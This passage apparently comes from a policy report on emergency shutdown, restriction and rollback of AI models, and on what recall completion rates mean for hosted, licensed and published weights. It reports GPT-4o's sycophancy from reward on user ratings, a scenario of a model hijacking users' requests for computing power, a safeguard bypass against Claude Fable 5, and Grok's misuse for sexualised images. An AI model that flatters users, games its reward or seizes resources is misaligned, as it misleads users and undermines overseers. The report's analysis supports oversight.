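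### The case for and against an emergency shutdown power

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that developers report national security incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe, and anything that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. For example, if a developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice find security flaws, it would have to report a demonstration that the model could, even if nobody had been harmed. This definition of an incident would cover many warning signs that California's does not.

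Ortega models the proposal on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Aviation shows the value of speed. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, before investigators had established the full cause. By comparison, the EU's limit of 15 working days could leave a dangerous AI system in use for three weeks. An agency may also know about attacks that no single company can see because they are spread across several companies' models, and it does not lose sales when it stops a model from being used.

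A false alarm can be disruptive, and the June directive to Anthropic showed that an order can affect far more people than it targets. Hospitals and businesses could suffer serious harm if a model they depend on were withdrawn without warning. Users might switch to published weights that nobody monitors. A government could abuse the power to order withdrawals by punishing a company it dislikes, and officials may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. Developers might report less if they fear that an honest report could get their main product withdrawn. The EU Code tries to reduce this fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

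The arguments support giving an agency a narrow power to order the withdrawal of hosted models when severe harm appears imminent and the developer will not act. The agency should have to consider restricting the model first, publish its reasons as far as security allows, and exempt essential users where this is safe. An order could expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. That would give the agency time to examine the logs and the developer time to contest the evidence, while limiting the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated decision.

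## Restricting or rolling back a hosted model

Shutting down a hosted model is the most drastic measure its operator can take, and several milder ones may stop the harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the measures into five groups. Its framework covers only models whose developer controls access.

### Five groups of measures

| Limit on | Examples | Harm it suits | What it breaks |
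|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Block certain accounts, or admit only approved ones | Misuse by people the operator can identify | Blocking hits some innocent users; an approved list shuts out everyone else |
| Frequency | Cap prompts, tool calls or the number of applications | Harm that depends on volume, such as spam or automated attacks | Long agent tasks and busy commercial services |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can consider at once, stop fine-tuning | One dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen | Legitimate work that resembles the dangerous kind |
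| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing or other tools | Mistakes that matter mainly in certain settings | Products built for those settings |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, delete it | Severe harm with an unknown cause, or harm that nothing narrower stops | Everything that depends on the model |

A cap on prompts cannot prevent a harm that takes only one answer to cause. To limit uses, the operator must know its customers, and O'Brien and colleagues note that the people using a customer's product are harder to identify than the customer. They also caution that further training may steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

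Removing access from the wrong group of users can let the harm continue. On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs with the chatbot Grok, and many used it to undress the people in them. The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026). On 9 January X restricted the feature to paying users, according to The Independent. Fewer people could then misuse it, but anyone willing to pay could continue.

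On 14 January X limited the capability itself, blocking the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for paying users too, DW reported. The separate Grok app reportedly still produced such images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The same article cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, a rate at which each day of delay added about 270,000. The total includes 23,000 images of children.

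An operator also can't apply a limit without the tools to enforce it. After the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. It isn't clear that they would be an improvement, because verifying the nationality of every chatbot user would seriously intrude on people's privacy.

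The models returned with tighter restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 returned first to an approved list of US organisations.

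In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the shutdown was disproportionate because a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the only working attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other companies can repeat its comparison of the models.

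### The rollback procedure

The operator should preserve the evidence first, because changing the system can destroy it. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal that invites criticism, proposes that the developer use the first six hours to secure logs, record the model version and save the full sequence of prompts and outputs. Staff would keep their record of what the model did separate from any explanation of it, and write that record before a convenient explanation becomes the official one. The operator can pause access while it copies the logs, so preserving evidence need not delay containment.

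Containment means stopping the harm from spreading with whatever works fastest, such as closing an account or adding a filter. Fixing the cause comes later and may take weeks.

If the fault came with an update, the operator then looks for a known-good version, one with a record of use without this harm. The version has to include the model and everything around it. None of the three faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 was in the model's weights, so restoring an older model alone would have fixed none of them.

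The operator should test the old version before bringing it back, since it may have flaws that the new one fixed. Suppose the new version fails dangerously 20 times per million conversations, and the old one fails in a different way 5 times per million. Rolling back is an improvement if the failures are equally serious. If each of the old version's failures does five times as much harm, the old version is worse, and the operator should restrict the new one instead. The two versions may also share the same fault. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power, and its developer refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

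Next the operator switches traffic to the old version, usually in steps so that a new problem doesn't reach everyone at once. It also has to tell customers. O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical ones first, such as the makers of mental health apps, and reaching individual subscribers by email and a public announcement. Xiyue suggests telling the public whether access has stopped, why, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, but sharing details that would help someone repeat the attack only with people who need them.

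The operator then checks that the harm has fallen in every app and on every platform that serves the model. X's experience with the separate Grok app is a good reason to check each one. The final review covers the root cause and why earlier tests missed it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend outside testing before a repaired model returns, and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

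### Gradual rollouts and pinned versions

Releasing an update to a few users first can limit the harm it does before the developer rolls it back. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and an update causes a serious failure in one of every 100,000. If the developer takes three days to notice and react, a full release causes 3,000 failures, while a release to 1% of users causes 30. The smaller release helps because people take time to react. If a monitor automatically stopped the update after 30 failures, both releases would cause the same total harm, the full release in 43 minutes and the 1% release in three days.

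A business that uses a model through an API can often pin its product to an exact version, so that the product doesn't change whenever the developer updates the default. This lets the business test a new version before adopting it. But restoring the old default doesn't help a customer who pinned the faulty version, and a safety fix doesn't reach a customer who pinned an older one. The operator therefore needs the technical means and the contractual right to override a pin in an emergency.

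### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, had given a simpler explanation, that the company focused too much on short-term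 feedback.

The tests before launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the other results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

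The results of the user trial were weaker evidence than they seemed, because they included thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had rewarded the model for earning. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version back and paying users would follow, according to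 Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI published dates but not exact times. If the rollout began around midday on Thursday, the first fix came after roughly 80 hours, and the rollback began after about 100 hours and ended after about 125. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Limiting the update to 5% of them over that weekend would have spared most people, but delayed the full release by a few days.

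Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. It had released this update without an announcement, and promised to announce even subtle ones in future, along with their known limitations. In its first account it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several default personalities. The restored version was probably still sycophantic, since staff had worried about sycophancy before the update, but much less so than the version it replaced.

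### How long detection and response take

| Case | How the problem came to light | Time from launch to response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and monitoring, within about three days | First fix after three days; rollback complete after five |
| Grok image editing, December 2025 | Public outcry | Paying users only after 11 days; capability block after 16 |
| Claude Code, less reasoning by default, March 2026 | User complaints soon after launch | Reversed after 34 days |
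| Claude Code, bug that deleted reasoning, March 2026 | User complaints; more than a week to find the cause | Fixed after 15 days |
| Claude Code, instruction to be brief, April 2026 | A broader set of tests | Reversed after 4 days |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Amazon's report, which reached the government | Shut down after 3 days; restored 19 days later |

These cases differ too much in severity to be used to rank the companies, but switching a model or a setting was seldom the slow part. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. The longest delay in the table came after Anthropic deliberately made Claude Code reason less so that it would respond faster. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried notices and a more visible setting, and reversed the change only after most people kept the default. In the case of the bug, engineers spent most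 of the delay finding the cause. A faster rollback system would not have helped in either case, but automatic comparison with the previous version might have.

Anthropic has since promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code.

### When people depend on a model

Early chatbots were easy to withdraw. In 2016, Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that posted abuse on Twitter, after about 16 hours. In 2022, Meta took down its public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly any other products had come to depend on either model by then, and worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once many products depend on it.

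When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed about nine older models from ChatGPT at once, including GPT-4o, which people had been using for over a year. Edwards (2025), in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, described the reaction as one of the most intense user revolts in ChatGPT's history. OpenAI gives business customers who use the API advance notice of a retirement, but it had given ChatGPT's users none. Altman apologised, and OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o for the users who had complained, according to The Week's *GPT-5*.

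OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million users, that would be 100,000 people, and people who use a model until it is retired are likely to be the most attached to it.

Users' attachment to a companion chatbot may be harmful, and may also make the chatbot harder to withdraw. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study which found that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality. Doctors have a similar problem with drugs that cause dependence, and usually lower the dose gradually. An operator could also phase out a chatbot gradually by warning users, letting them save their conversations and limiting daily use for a few weeks before withdrawing it. But if a model encourages suicide, the operator should shut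 it down at once and direct users to human help.

Businesses have more practical reasons to object. A company may have built its whole product on one model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. The model may also behave differently when it is restored. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, told business customers not to expect the service to work as it had before the 19-day suspension, because of new safeguards and changes to access.

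The more users depend on a model, the more evidence a developer needs before withdrawal is the best choice. In the earlier example of a graded threshold, withdrawal caused users a loss of 20 units a week and became better than restriction once the signal was at least 53% likely to be true. That threshold rises to 87% if dependence raises the loss to 30 units, and falls to 20% if a good substitute cuts it to 10 units. Preparing substitutes therefore lets a developer withdraw a model on weaker evidence.

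### Preparing for a withdrawal

The most useful preparation is a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or a person. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their safety-critical customers to agree on one in advance and write it into their contracts. A fallback from the same company is the simplest to arrange, and it would have worked in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available. It would fail if the whole company went offline. A model from another company would still be available then, but it needs separate testing because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another.

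Contracts can also give a developer a reason to bring a dangerous model back early, if they entitle customers to compensation whenever the service is unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an exception for emergency withdrawals. Customers would then bear more of the loss, so they should get something in return, such as credit towards another model or help switching to one.

Notice periods suit a planned retirement or a fault that is tolerable for a few weeks, but not misuse, because attackers would learn from the announced end date how long they have left.

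Exempting hospitals or emergency services from a shutdown makes sense if the danger comes from other users, but much less sense if the model itself is at fault, because wrong answers would do the most damage in those services. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the exempt customers keep receiving faulty answers to about 15% of their requests. In another scenario, a company refuses to exempt anyone because attackers could break into the exempt accounts.

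None of these arrangements is reliable until somebody has practised it. A developer could move a few willing customers to their fallbacks for an hour each quarter and record how long the switch took and what stopped working. Drills also show whether staff know what they can do without approval. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a fault that appears at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the security team suspects a break-in. The chief executive is asleep, but the written plan allows the team leader to shut the model down, and the team leader does so.

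### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback changes future answers but does not undo what the model has already done. An agent may have sent emails, deleted files, bought things or published software that other people installed. Its tasks may also keep running after the rollback. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe scheduled tasks that start when an email arrives and a browser that can stay signed in to websites. The older model could take over those tasks and signed-in sessions. The operator should pause the tasks, end the sessions and use its logs to find the people affected by earlier actions, many of whom will not have an account with the operator.

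Restricting a hosted model does not retract what it has already produced. If the model has given someone a working attack or another person's medical details, closing that person's account only prevents further requests. Blocking Grok's image editing did not delete the millions of images already on X, and people could have saved copies elsewhere. A user who left a job or stopped taking a medicine on a sycophantic model's advice needs to know that the advice was unreliable. A general announcement may not reach that user, so the operator should contact the users most likely to have received harmful answers, if it can identify them without intruding further on their privacy.

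Cloud partners may also still be serving the faulty version, so a developer should ask each partner to confirm that it has stopped. If somebody has stolen the weights, the developer has no more control over that copy than if it had published the model.

The model's answers may already be in other models' training data. Competitors and researchers often train on a stronger model's outputs, which can pass on a fault such as sycophancy. The developer can also pass the fault to its own later models. For example, the ratings that users gave to the sycophantic GPT-4o would reward the same behaviour again if OpenAI trained a later model on them. A developer should therefore label all the data it collected from a faulty version and keep it out of future training.

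## How much of a recall gets completed

A rollback reaches only the copies that an operator controls. When customers hold the product, a recall works only if enough of them accept the remedy, so regulators measure how many do. Some of the best data are on car recalls, because US manufacturers must report their progress to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, for eight quarters and then once a year for three years.

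### What the formula counts

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) uses this formula:

Completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Remedied vehicles include those inspected and found to need no repair and those returned to the manufacturer's inventory. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 560 and learns that 300 were exported or scrapped. Those 300 are subtracted from the total, so the completion rate is 560 ÷ 700, or 80%. Without the deduction it would be 56%.

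The deduction makes sense for a scrapped car, which can no longer hurt anyone, but an exported car may still be dangerous to its new owner. NHTSA also cannot independently verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired or how many it should deduct.

The average completion rate depends on how the analyst weights the recalls. If all 700 vehicles in one recall get the remedy and 86% of 3,000 vehicles in another do, the simple average is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles have the remedy. NHTSA's study calculates the share of all recalled vehicles that were remedied, so a few very large recalls can dominate a year's figure.

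### Why many cars go unrepaired

The study covered 3,297 recalls of cars and other light vehicles from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarter of reporting, about 15 months after a remedy became available, the major manufacturers had remedied 61% of the vehicles. The yearly figure ranged from 52% to 69%. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average of 73.4% for recalls that began in 2024, but that average also includes heavy vehicles and school buses.

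Owners are more likely to respond when the remedy is ready. The completion rate was roughly 80% when manufacturers told owners about an available remedy within 60 days of reporting the defect, and roughly 50% when this took a year. Some of the difference may reflect the kinds of defect that take a long time to fix. Still, an owner who contacts a dealer and learns that there are no parts may not try again. Larger recalls are more prone to delay. From 2021 to 2025, 79% of vehicle recalls had a final remedy within two months, but these covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles.

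Completion rates also appear to fall as vehicles age. The rate was 84% when the oldest vehicle in a recall was no more than three years old, probably 63% when it was four to nine years old, and probably 34% when it was older. NHTSA's table swaps the last two figures, but this contradicts the text of its report, and the agency's figures for individual model years indicate that the table is mislabeled. New cars often return to the dealer for servicing under warranty, while older ones change hands and the manufacturer loses track of them.

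The recall of Takata's exploding airbags involved old vehicles and a severe shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz remedied 70.2% of the vehicles in its other recalls by the fifth quarter, but only 12.2% of those with Takata airbags. The vehicles still unrepaired had an average model year of 2007. Leaving these older vehicles unrepaired was particularly dangerous because the risk from the inflators rises with age and long exposure to heat and humidity.

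*Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that manufacturers later achieved a much higher completion rate, almost 80%, for the Takata recalls. They contacted owners at least monthly, explained the danger more vividly, and offered loan cars and repairs at home. Federal law does not require owners to have a recalled car repaired, so manufacturers had to persuade them.

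Completion rates also depended heavily on who sent the notice. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) describes letters from state motor vehicle departments that produced repair rates two to three times those from manufacturers' notices alone. In Virginia, emails to toll-road customers achieved completion rates eight to ten times those of other methods. These organisations had current addresses, and owners trusted them. The results come from particular campaigns, so the gains might not be the same size for another product. Even a good messenger cannot reach every vehicle, and up to 30% of those in the Takata recalls were eventually classified as unreachable.

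Recalls of tyres, child seats and other equipment have much lower completion rates than vehicle recalls. For recalls that began from 2021 to 2023, none of these equipment categories averaged above 40% in any year, while vehicles averaged between 61.5% and 72.6%. NHTSA's main explanation is that states register vehicles, which makes their owners easier to find. Similarly, an AI developer can find customers who hold accounts or licences more easily than people who downloaded a model anonymously.

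### Products that people throw away or use up

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees goods such as toys and household appliances, tracks the correction rate, which is the share of recalled units that companies have repaired, replaced or refunded. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 closed cases. That figure includes unsold stock in factories, warehouses and shops, which companies can recover much more easily than goods in people's homes.

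Suppose a company recalls 100 heaters, 60 in warehouses and 40 in homes, and recovers all 60 from the warehouses but only five from the homes. The overall recovery rate is 65%, but the rate for heaters in homes, where they could start a fire, is only 12.5%. In the CPSC's data for the workshop, the correction rate among consumers was about 6% after a press release and about 50% after direct notice. Direct notice may not explain the whole gap, because companies can send it only to customers they can identify, and those customers may differ from the rest.

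A recall can also succeed despite a low correction rate. GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Processes for Addressing Product Defect Cases* (2020) gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall may throw the toy away, which removes the danger but does not count as a correction. If parents return 100 of 1,000 toys and throw away another 600, the correction rate is 10%, although 70% of the toys are gone. Toys that children lost or broke before the recall also lower the rate, because they still count toward the total.

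So the CPSC also checks whether companies are carrying out their recalls. Its staff visit shops to see whether the product has left the shelves, and contact some consumers. But GAO found that the agency did not consistently make more checks for more dangerous products. In two recalls of similar size, with the same hazard rating and about 30 injuries each, staff made 70 checks for one and 11 for the other. A quarter of companies submitted fewer than half of their required monthly progress reports.

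Drug recalls also require a decision about depth, which is the furthest point in the supply chain that the recall should reach, such as wholesalers, pharmacies or patients. The FDA assigns each recall to a class according to the danger. Class I covers drugs with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm, and Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause harm.

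The company then does effectiveness checks, contacting the businesses or people that should have received the notice to confirm that they acted on it. Depending on the recall, it may check all of them, 10%, 2% or none. The FDA can also do its own audit. A check on a pharmacy shows that it removed the drug from its shelves, but not that patients stopped taking what they had at home.

A drug recall cannot recover doses that patients have already taken. Suppose a company has shipped 100,000 bottles, patients have finished 70,000, and the recall recovers 24,000 of the remaining 30,000. The recall has recovered 80% of the remaining bottles but prevented at most 24% of the possible exposure. An earlier recall could have recovered a smaller share of the bottles remaining at that time and still protected more people.

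### Recalls by software update

Some vehicle recalls need only a software update, which the manufacturer can send over the internet. These recalls are the closest match to rolling back a hosted model, because the owner does not have to take the car to a dealer.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles with Autopilot, a system that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. Tesla said that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. It sent the fix as an online software update, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 89.7% of the vehicles by its first filing, in May 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025, which left about 24,000 without the update.

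Another Tesla recall from 2023 concerned seat belts that could detach from their anchors, a fault that software cannot repair. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) shows a completion rate of 25% in the first quarterly report, 54% in the second and 87.4% in the eighth. The first report came sooner after owners received their letters than in the Autopilot recall, so comparing the first reports exaggerates the gap between the two recalls. But the Autopilot recall had reached 94% by its second report.

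NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers 12 other Tesla recalls, including the one for seat belts, that reached their eighth return in 2025. The five largest had completion rates above 96%, while the other seven ranged from 69.4% to 88.7%. The list does not identify which recalls were fixed by software, and NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, so the Autopilot and seat-belt recalls illustrate more clearly what remote updates can do.

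The speed of a recall matters as well as its final completion rate. Suppose two recalls both reach 90%, one rising steadily over a week and the other over a year. Averaged over that year, about 11% of the products are unrepaired in the first recall and 55% in the second, so users face about five times as much exposure in the slower recall.

### A remedy can be installed and still not work

NHTSA closed its original Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In *EA22002 Close Resume*, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were, in some circumstances, insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

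The agency immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the update and preliminary tests of updated vehicles as reasons. By then most of the vehicles had received the update, so a low completion rate could not explain these concerns.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes 20 crashes of vehicles that already had the update. In nine, the vehicle hit something or someone in its path. In six, it lost control on a slippery road, and in five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. When NHTSA's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began with the old and new software.

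One part of the remedy was a setting that made Autopilot simpler to turn on. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is more likely to realise what has happened. But drivers of recalled vehicles had to choose the setting, and they could change it back, even while driving. A vehicle could therefore count as remedied even if its driver had never used the setting.

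These were grounds for an inquiry but do not prove that the remedy failed. A total of 20 crashes cannot show whether crashes became less frequent, because it does not account for how far people drove. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven with Autopilot on, separately for vehicles with and without the update. If there were 60 crashes in a billion miles without the update and 20 in 500 million miles with it, the crash rate would be a third lower with the update. Even then, the agency would need to check whether the two groups drove on similar roads.

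A simple formula separates completion from effectiveness:

Share of harm prevented = s × e

Here, s is the share of future harm that would have come from the products people remedied, and e is the share of that harm the remedy prevents. If the remedied products are typical, s equals the completion rate. An update that reaches 98.8% of vehicles but prevents half of the harm in each would prevent 49% of the total. A repair that reaches 61% of vehicles and prevents 90% of the harm in each would prevent 55%.

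### Applying the formula to AI

The completion rate for a hosted model can approach 100% within hours or days. Counting requests is more useful than counting copies, since one server may handle far more requests than another. If the operator has moved 99 million of 100 million daily requests to a safer version, completion is 99%. The remaining 1% may come from customers who pinned the old version or from a cloud partner that has not switched yet.

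The operator can also measure e. If the faulty version gave 20 dangerous answers per million conversations and the restored one gives 5, the rollback prevents 75% of the harm in the conversations it reaches, or about 74% of the total harm at 99% completion. Moving the last million conversations would add less than one percentage point, so the operator should spend most of its effort improving the restored version.

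When customers run licensed copies on their own machines, the developer knows how many received the weights and can ask each one to replace or delete them, much as a carmaker can contact registered owners. If 45 of 50 customers comply, the completion rate is 90%. But if the other five account for 40% of the model's total use, the recall covers only 60% of use. Developers should report both figures.

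A customer's statement that it has deleted a model is weak evidence, because the customer may still have a backup. As in drug recalls, the developer could check every customer after a severe fault but only a sample after a minor one. Its contracts would need to let it inspect records of which model version each customer is running. An inspection could confirm that a customer has stopped running the old version, but it could miss a hidden copy.

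| Form of release | Numerator | Denominator | What the rate can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Requests that the safer version handles | All requests | Pinned versions and cloud partners, if the operator counts only its own default service |
| Licensed copies | Copies that customers have replaced or deleted | Copies supplied, less those deleted before the recall | Backups, and large differences in use between customers |
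| Published weights | Unknown | Unknown | The rate is undefined |

For published weights, neither the numerator nor the denominator of the completion rate is known. A download count includes copies that people deleted soon after, much as the CPSC's denominator includes toys that families lost years ago, and it leaves out copies that people passed on privately. Someone who deletes the weights after a warning has no reason to tell the developer, and if the files are removed from a hosting site, the developer still cannot tell how many downloaded copies remain. The developer would also have to decide which derivative models still contain the fault.

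The number of copies can also grow during the recall, which cannot happen with cars. Suppose people delete 90 of 100 copies. If each of the ten remaining holders then makes nine more, there are 100 copies again.

A developer can still measure parts of the process, such as how many known downloaders received a warning or how many companies confirmed switching to a safer version. These figures are useful if the developer describes them accurately. Calling them a completion rate would wrongly imply that the developer knows how many copies exist.

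### When the most dangerous users keep their copies

Even an accurate completion rate could mislead about how much risk a recall removes. Suppose a million copies of a model exist, and people who intend harm hold 1,000 of them. A recall removes 900,000 copies, for a completion rate of 90%. If those who comply are a random sample of all holders, the recall removes about 900 of the 1,000 copies held by people who intend harm. But if everyone who intends harm ignores the recall, all 1,000 of their copies remain, their share of all copies rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the risk of deliberate misuse is unchanged.

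Developers should expect something closer to the second outcome, because people who want to misuse a model have the strongest reason to keep it. The completion rate can overstate the reduction in risk even if some of them comply. If they are a tenth as likely to comply as other users, the recall will remove only about 90 of their copies, or 9%. The risk may fall by less than that, since people who lose their copies can get new ones from those who kept theirs.

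The recall may still prevent accidents. Suppose each copy held by an ordinary user causes an average of 0.01 units of accidental harm a year, and each copy held by someone who intends harm causes 50 units. Before the recall, accidents account for 9,990 units and deliberate misuse for 50,000. If only ordinary users comply, accidental harm falls by about 90%, to 990 units, but total harm falls by only 15%, from 59,990 units to 50,990.

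The same recall would do far more good if the fault mainly caused accidents, such as bad medical advice. With 50 units of deliberate harm a year instead of 50,000, total harm would fall from 10,040 units to 1,040, or by about 90%. A developer should therefore estimate the harm from mistakes and from deliberate misuse separately before deciding what a high completion rate would achieve.

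## What happens when published weights are taken down

Nobody can calculate a completion rate for published weights, but the record of actual removals gives some idea of what a removal achieves.

### Weights that their developers tried to take back

Researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published the language model WizardLM-2 on GitHub and Hugging Face on 15 April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. The next day the researchers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, Android Authority reported. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) adds that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication. But several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety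 Test*.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had started hosting WizardLM-2 almost at once and kept it available after the withdrawal. It then had another company, Vijil, test the model for toxicity. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports a score of 98.3, where 100 is best, compared with 89.5 for the Mistral model that WizardLM-2 was based on, which anyone could still download. Although OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and the test covered only toxicity, the failed removal probably did little damage in this case.

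The video company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted it in August 2024 without giving a reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. They recommended that sites stop distributing models that were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and lacked safeguards.

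Users quickly uploaded copies, and these became very popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) ranks models added to Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. An upload named "stable-diffusion-v1-5" came second with 2.4%, behind DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%. Another, with "archive" added to the name, had 1.1%. Some of the downloads were probably made automatically by software in which programmers had replaced the deleted address with that of a copy.

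In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, but about a week later somebody posted them publicly as a BitTorrent download. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub disabled a program that downloaded the weights, but the notices could not stop people from sharing the weights over BitTorrent. Within weeks, programmers had LLaMA running on laptops. In July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

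A similar case occurred in 2026 with Mage-Flow, a Microsoft image generator. Microsoft (2026) dates its release on Hugging Face to 22 July. It stayed up for at least about a week, and Microsoft does not seem to have explained its removal. A user who had saved the files uploaded them again. M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, describes this copy as unaltered, points out that the model's MIT licence allows redistribution, and offers to delete it if a rights holder objects. Microsoft could probably get this copy removed by asking. That would leave Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, a separate version repackaged for a popular image-making program and partly compressed, as well as Microsoft's code on GitHub.

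Google's removal of Gemma was much narrower. At the end of October 2025, Google took the open-weight model off AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. The current version, Gemma 3, had been on the site since March. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API, and anyone could still download the weights. Google had restricted access to Gemma rather than withdrawing it, but this suited the harm fairly well, because casual users of the website were the most likely to believe a false answer.

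### Removals by hosting sites

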